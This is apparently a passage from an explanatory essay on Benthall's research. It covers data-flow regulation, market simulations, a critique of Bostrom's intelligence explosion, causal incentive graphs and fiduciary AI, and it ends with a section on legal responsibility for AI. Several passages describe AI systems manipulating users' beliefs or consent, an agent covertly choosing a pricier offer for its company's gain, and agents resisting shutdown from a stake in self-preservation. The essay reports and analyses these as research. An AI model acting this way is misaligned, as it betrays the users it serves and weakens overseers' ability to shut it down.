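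The two diagrams improve on the dissertation's models, in which every agent knows the true causal structure. Benthall acknowledged in the dissertation that agents rarely do. The new measure depends mainly on the hidden arrows. Buyers and sellers who haggle also depend on each other's strategies, but people don't call that manipulation if both sides know what is going on. A regulator would therefore need to find out what users believe as well as where their data goes, which is one reason the proposal includes surveys.

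To catch the next such case, the regulator would require social media companies to register the interfaces through which outsiders can extract data, and political advertisers to disclose their sources of information and their revenue. If some advertisers earned noticeably more from groups that use social media heavily, the regulator would investigate, because social media use and advertisers' revenue are independent in the approved diagram. The correlation could easily be a false alarm. Young people may both use social media more and respond more to a particular campaign, in which case age would produce the correlation without any leak, as the ranking did in the classroom example. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla seem right to use the correlation only as a reason to look further.

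They call their diagrams "simple and unrealistic" and the scheme an ideal type. The regulator would need the power to ban flows and impose large fines. They say European data protection authorities have this power, but the FTC would have to be given it. Realistic diagrams may be too large to solve easily, and the parties may never agree on what a context is for. The regulator would also collect a great deal of data itself, and those flows would have to be appropriate too.

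### Simulating many different agents

The dissertation's games have a few players and simple, known odds, so Benthall could solve them by hand. He proposed using simulation to study data games further. In an agent-based model, each simulated person or firm follows its own rules as it interacts with the others. *Agent-Based Modeling as a Legal Theory Tool* (2021), which he wrote with Strandburg, points out that the method is nearly absent from legal writing that evaluates and proposes regulations. In *At the Boundary of Law and Software* (2021), Benthall, Tschantz and colleagues suggested using it to hold software accountable, by simulating the house buyers, job seekers or insurance applicants whom a program affects. Most of the same team published a 2022 paper on privacy and the efficacy of contact tracing, which appears in NYU Law's *law and complexity*.

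In finance, Benthall could build on his work for Econ-ARK. *Simulating Heterogeneous Portfolio Choices and Financial Market Outcomes*, by Benthall, Carroll and colleagues, models households that earn, consume and put their savings into either a risky or a risk-free asset. When the households had different expectations about asset prices, the simulation could produce market crashes. Ignorance of the risky asset's fundamental value could contribute to a crisis. A data game would represent this ignorance by leaving out the arrow from the asset's true value to the household's decision.

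Giving consumers more market power lowered the risky asset's price and made it more volatile. Benthall and his co-authors take this to suggest that consumption dampens bubbles but speeds up collapses, presumably because households sell the asset to pay for what they consume.

His open-source toolkit for such simulations, *SHARKFin*, includes a simple market in which the price stays at a fixed multiple of a randomly changing dividend. Trading can't move the price in that market, so simulating a crash caused by households' beliefs requires a market model that responds to their orders. The published simulations show that differing expectations can be enough to crash a simulated market. Measuring how much they contributed to a real crash would require fitting the model to data on what households expected and how they traded.

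## What has he argued about AI risk, alignment and legal responsibility?

Benthall first wrote about AI risk while he was at Berkeley. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a machine might improve itself so fast that it would decide humanity's future. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) called this worry misplaced and wanted people to think about access to data and hardware instead.

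### The intelligence explosion

As Benthall reconstructs it, Bostrom's argument starts from the idea that more intelligence helps with almost any goal. An intelligent machine would therefore try to become more intelligent, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. It would pull far ahead of everyone else. Since its goals would probably not match human values, the result could be catastrophic.

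Bostrom expresses the speed of this process as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where $I$ is intelligence, $O$ is optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) and $R$ is recalcitrance, or how strongly the system resists being made more intelligent. Some of the effort comes from outside researchers and some from the system itself, so $O$ rises with $I$. If $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

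Benthall's objection is that $R$ may rise too, because a system will find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for the rest. If $O$ and $R$ both rise in a straight line with $I$, growth settles down to a steady speed. The difference is large even over a short time. Suppose intelligence starts at 1:

| Optimization power | Recalcitrance | Intelligence after five time units |
|---|---|---|
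| $I + 1$ | 1 | About 296 |
| $I + 1$ | $I + 1$ | 6 |
| $100(I + 1)$ | $I + 1$ | 501 |

The last row shows a weakness in the argument. Benthall infers from linear growth that the risk is much less catastrophic, but linear growth can be very fast if the system is good enough at improving itself. Since Bostrom's quantities have no units, the equation can't show which row resembles the real world.

Benthall therefore looked at one skill in detail. Prediction helps with almost any goal, including hacking and manipulating people, so he argued that there can be no explosion if prediction is hard to improve. He modelled a predictor with Bayes' rule,

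$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

where $P(H)$, the prior, is how probable a hypothesis seems before the data $D$ arrive, and $P(H \mid D)$ is how probable it seems afterwards. The system can try to improve four things.

| What it improves | What limits the improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | Nothing is more accurate than applying the rule exactly |
| Speed | The hardware it runs on |
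| Prior | Without data, it has no intelligent way to choose a better one |
| Data | No fixed limit, but it has to interact with the world to get more |

Recalcitrance becomes infinite for accuracy and speed as the system reaches the limit, and is infinite from the start for the prior. Only data, and hardware if the system can acquire it, allow continued growth, and both depend on the system's surroundings.

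Benthall posted the paper to an online forum and asked for feedback. Several readers replied that he had shown only that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which few people doubted. That limit may lie far above human ability. To prevent an explosion, recalcitrance would have to rise quickly in the range just above human level, and he gave little evidence that it does.

One reader also objected to the model of reasoning, arguing that exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for most real problems, so much of intelligence consists of finding good approximations with limited time, memory and data. The reader added that a system can learn a better prior from past experience, and that one with internet access would have far more data than it could process. Another reader defended the more modest point that nobody should treat recalcitrance as a constant.

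That modest point holds, but the paper doesn't refute Bostrom, as its subtitle says it does. Benthall concedes that his reasoning is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

The limits he describes also apply to a system that works alone on its own code. An AI company that uses its models for research also buys chips, gathers data and runs experiments. Rapid progress at such a company would count against the idea that recalcitrance rises steeply in practice. It would not affect his claim about an isolated system, but that claim matters less if companies keep supplying their systems with what they need.

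Benthall's practical conclusion fits this case better than his theory does. He argued that if data and hardware limit growth, regulators who control computing equipment and data storage may matter more than the people who design algorithms, but he did not work out any rules. One reader pointed out that limits on hardware would also affect ordinary businesses that run servers, and that one government could not bind the others.

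### Incentives in causal graphs

By 2023 Benthall belonged to a group around Tom Everitt that uses causal models to study AI safety. He co-authored four of the five posts in the Causal Incentives Working Group's sequence *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*: the introduction and the posts on causality, incentives and reward hacking. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues wrote the other, *Agency from a causal perspective*.

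Everitt, Hammond and colleagues write in the introduction that artificial agents are widely considered the main existential threat from advanced AI, because many goals are easier to reach with more influence over the world. Benthall's tone was very different in 2017, when he advised people worried about AI's future to put their attention elsewhere. The two positions are compatible, since an agent can be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Benthall is also one of eight coauthors, so the introduction doesn't show that he would put it that way himself.

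*Incentives from a causal perspective*, a post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, examines when an agent has reason to control something. It uses the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to turn on his sprinkler after reading the weather forecast. He wants green grass, which depends on both the weather and the sprinkler. He has a reason to control the grass and can do so with the sprinkler. He would also like to control the weather, but he can't because the sprinkler doesn't affect it.

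An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its payoff:

$$\text{decision} \rightarrow \text{variable} \rightarrow \text{payoff}$$

To make the idea precise, the group imagines splitting the decision into two copies. One can affect the world only through the variable in question, and the other has all the remaining effects. The incentive exists if changing the first copy changes the agent's payoff.

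This becomes a safety problem when people would rather the agent left the variable alone. If a content recommender can change what its users believe, and those beliefs affect how often they click, then a system that maximizes clicks has an incentive to change them, even if nobody intended it. A designer who sees this path in the graph can try to train the system on an objective that ignores effects through users' beliefs.

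The concept and its proofs come from *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues. Benthall is not one of that paper's five authors, so here he helped present the group's ideas.

A graph of this kind shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. The simple test also assumes a single decision by a single agent. With several agents, one may lose by learning more, because an opponent who knows it has learned more becomes more cautious. Benthall had studied this kind of effect in his data games.

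### Software with fiduciary duties

In 2023, Benthall addressed AI alignment in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, written with David Shekman of Northwestern's law school. The paper starts from the fact that no contract covers everything. Users agree to terms they haven't read, and their instructions to complex software leave a great deal unspecified. A system that maximizes advertising clicks can even learn to present its interface so that people consent without understanding what they are agreeing to.

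The law already deals with such gaps in medicine, legal practice and trusts by imposing duties of loyalty and care. Benthall and Shekman call a system a Fiduciary AI if it upholds the duties its operator owes. They take no position on which companies should owe these duties. For companies that do, they offer six steps, which can be illustrated with a firm whose app invests its clients' savings.

The designer first uses contextual integrity to describe the context's purposes, roles and norms. In investment advice, these norms include carrying out clients' orders on the best terms available and keeping records.

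The principals here are the clients, but the firm's directors also owe duties to its shareholders. Critics such as Lina Khan and David Pozen have raised this conflict as an objection to making online platforms fiduciaries for their users. Benthall and Shekman reply that directors must obey the law anyway, and that penalties for betraying users would hurt shareholders too. The second argument works only if the penalties exceed what the firm gains by disloyalty.

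The designer must then assess the clients' best interests, which is probably the hardest step. The app could learn from behavior, but if it took a client's panicked sales in every downturn as a sign of what the client wants, it would learn to make the same sales. It could ask clients for their preferences, but people answer differently when a question mentions losses instead of gains. Surveys of well-being measure much that has nothing to do with investing.

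Under the prudent investor rule in trust law, a trustee follows modern portfolio theory and seeks the best return for the risk taken. An app built on this rule doesn't need a theory of what makes its clients happy. It might also overrule a client who wants to avoid certain companies for political reasons.

Patience raises another question about best interests. A standard model of decisions over time is

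$$V(s) = \max_a \; r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of being in situation $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, and $s'$ is the situation that follows. The discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, measures patience. With a yearly $\beta$ of 0.90, a reward of 1,000 in twenty years is worth about 122 today. With 0.97, it is worth about 544.

Benthall and Shekman suggest that an adviser could learn what a client values, then recommend what the client would do with a higher $\beta$. Many people would welcome this from a pension adviser. But a firm that charges a percentage of the savings it manages earns more when its clients spend less, so it has a motive to judge them too impatient.

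Combining clients' wishes matters little if each client has a separate account, but in a shared fund, a retired client may want steady income while a younger one wants growth. Social choice theory offers no perfect way to combine such wishes. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that uses voters' rankings to choose among three or more possible winners either lets one voter decide every outcome or sometimes rewards insincere voting. Fiduciary law is less demanding, since its duty of impartiality lets an agent treat principals unequally as long as the reason isn't favoritism or self-interest.

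Loyalty requires that the system not be designed against the clients' interests, and more specific duties, such as confidentiality and disclosing conflicts of interest, support this requirement. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to find an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 and picks the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with the seller. The user gets what he asked for and may never hear of the cheaper offer. An investment app could similarly favor funds that pay the firm a commission.

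The last step, care, obliges the firm to learn about foreseeable harms. Benthall and Shekman single out the assumptions a system relies on when it has little relevant data. Suppose the app initially assigns a 90% probability that a new client can afford risky shares. If the client's records are only 1.1 times as likely for someone who can afford the shares as for someone who can't, the probability rises to about 91%. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the starting assumption, which may have been a software default.

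Benthall and Shekman say that a Fiduciary AI would be sufficient for AI alignment, though not necessary. Whether it would be sufficient depends on what alignment means, since the app that overrules a client's political wishes may serve the client's financial needs without doing what the client wants. Their argument about scope is more convincing. An adviser that collects only the data it needs and acts only within its role can do less damage if its designers have misjudged the client's interests.

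They also warn that following the steps will be "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for compliance, since courts judge loyalty and care after the fact. The idea of a duty of loyalty has spread, and Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* recommends one for AI agents, limited to the task the user has delegated.

Calling software an agent is risky because users may trust it as they would a professional and stop checking its work. A human agent agrees to act for a principal, who keeps a right of control, but software cannot agree to anything. The model's developer and the platform may also both shape what the software does.

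Benthall and Shekman can answer the legal part of this objection because their scheme places the duties on the operator. The app doesn't need to consent or understand loyalty, and a client who suffers a loss can hold the firm to account. They have less to say about misplaced trust. Disclosing conflicts helps with disloyalty, but an adviser with no conflicts can still give bad advice. If a company has no fiduciary duties in law, the label would be harmful, since it would encourage users to trust the company without giving them any claim against it.

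### Who can be legally responsible?

Some legal scholars want to hold AI systems themselves responsible. In a 2026 working paper, Benthall and Christoph Salge, of the University of Hertfordshire, argue that an entity must have intrinsic motivations to be legally responsible for its actions. They reject the view that responsibility is a fiction society can attach to anything, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Benthall & Salge on AI and Legal Responsibility* (2026).

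Their theory of motivation comes from enactivism, which explains the mind through a living thing's continual effort to keep itself alive. A system that creates and maintains itself in this way has "constitutive autonomy". Benthall and Salge propose four tests for it, and a living cell shows roughly what each one involves:

| Test | In a living cell |
|---|---|
| Self-production | The cell makes its own components |
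| Organizational closure | Its processes keep one another going |
| Precariousness | It falls apart if those processes stop |
| Boundary formation | It builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings |

Tornadoes organize themselves too, but *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction* (2025) excludes them because they lack organizational closure. Precariousness matters because it means a system has to work to survive, as *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) explains, while a stone lasts without doing anything.

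Benthall and Salge apply the tests to children, corporations, autonomous vehicles, language model agents and possible future systems. They report that the results match settled law and clarify the debate about advanced AI.

Benthall (2026) argues in *Enactivism and the well-being of Artificial Intelligence* that enactivism excludes today's language models. Companies build these models through expensive data pipelines and many rounds of training, then run them on ordinary hardware. The models don't create themselves, and they have no intrinsic motive to preserve themselves. An agent might still resist shutdown to finish a task, but self-preservation would then be a means to someone else's end.

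Benthall and Salge say they worry less about the welfare of AI systems than about convincing imitations of sentience. They argue that if the law gave such systems duties that nobody could enforce, companies could use the systems as liability shields and avoid building safer products. This agrees with the fiduciary paper, in which the operator owes the duties.

Passing the tests can be at most a necessary condition for legal responsibility, since bacteria and newborn babies pass them and the law holds neither responsible. Something else, such as the ability to understand rules, has to account for the difference between a baby and an adult. Corporations pose the opposite problem, because courts regularly hold them liable, but it takes some argument to show that a company produces itself and forms its own boundary as a cell does.

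Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take the view that Benthall and Salge oppose. They argue that courts infer, impute and sometimes invent intent to assign blame and manage risk, rather than simply reporting someone's inner state, so they could do the same for software. This seems a better description of how courts work. Benthall and Salge have the better case on punishment, because a penalty has no effect on a system with nothing of its own to lose. A court could impute intent to software and still make the company pay, so imputing intent does not have to create the liability shield that Benthall fears.

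The hardest case for Benthall is an AI agent with no traceable operator, because denying that an agent can be responsible protects victims only when there is a company to sue. Seán Boddy and his co-authors start from this problem in proposing "legal bodies" for AI agents. Their abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). They cite the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as a warning.

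Future systems might pass the tests, depending on which version of enactivism one accepts. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a stricter version that ties autonomy to a living metabolism and softer ones that allow artificial forms of self-maintenance. Salge has explored the softer possibility. In 2016 he and Christian Guckelsberger tentatively suggested how artificial systems might come closer to constitutive autonomy, according to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018). They proposed having a system maximize its "empowerment", roughly its ability to influence what it will later sense.

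Benthall has since added his own tentative idea that minds depend on flows of energy rather than information. A refrigerator also uses energy to stay out of balance with its surroundings, so energy use alone can't distinguish minds from other things, and self-production would still have to account for most of the difference.

An engineer who built an AI to pass the four tests would give it a stake in its own survival. Bostrom feared that machines would come to value self-preservation as a means to other goals. A machine that could be responsible in Benthall and Salge's sense would value self-preservation for its own sake, which might make the machine harder to shut down.
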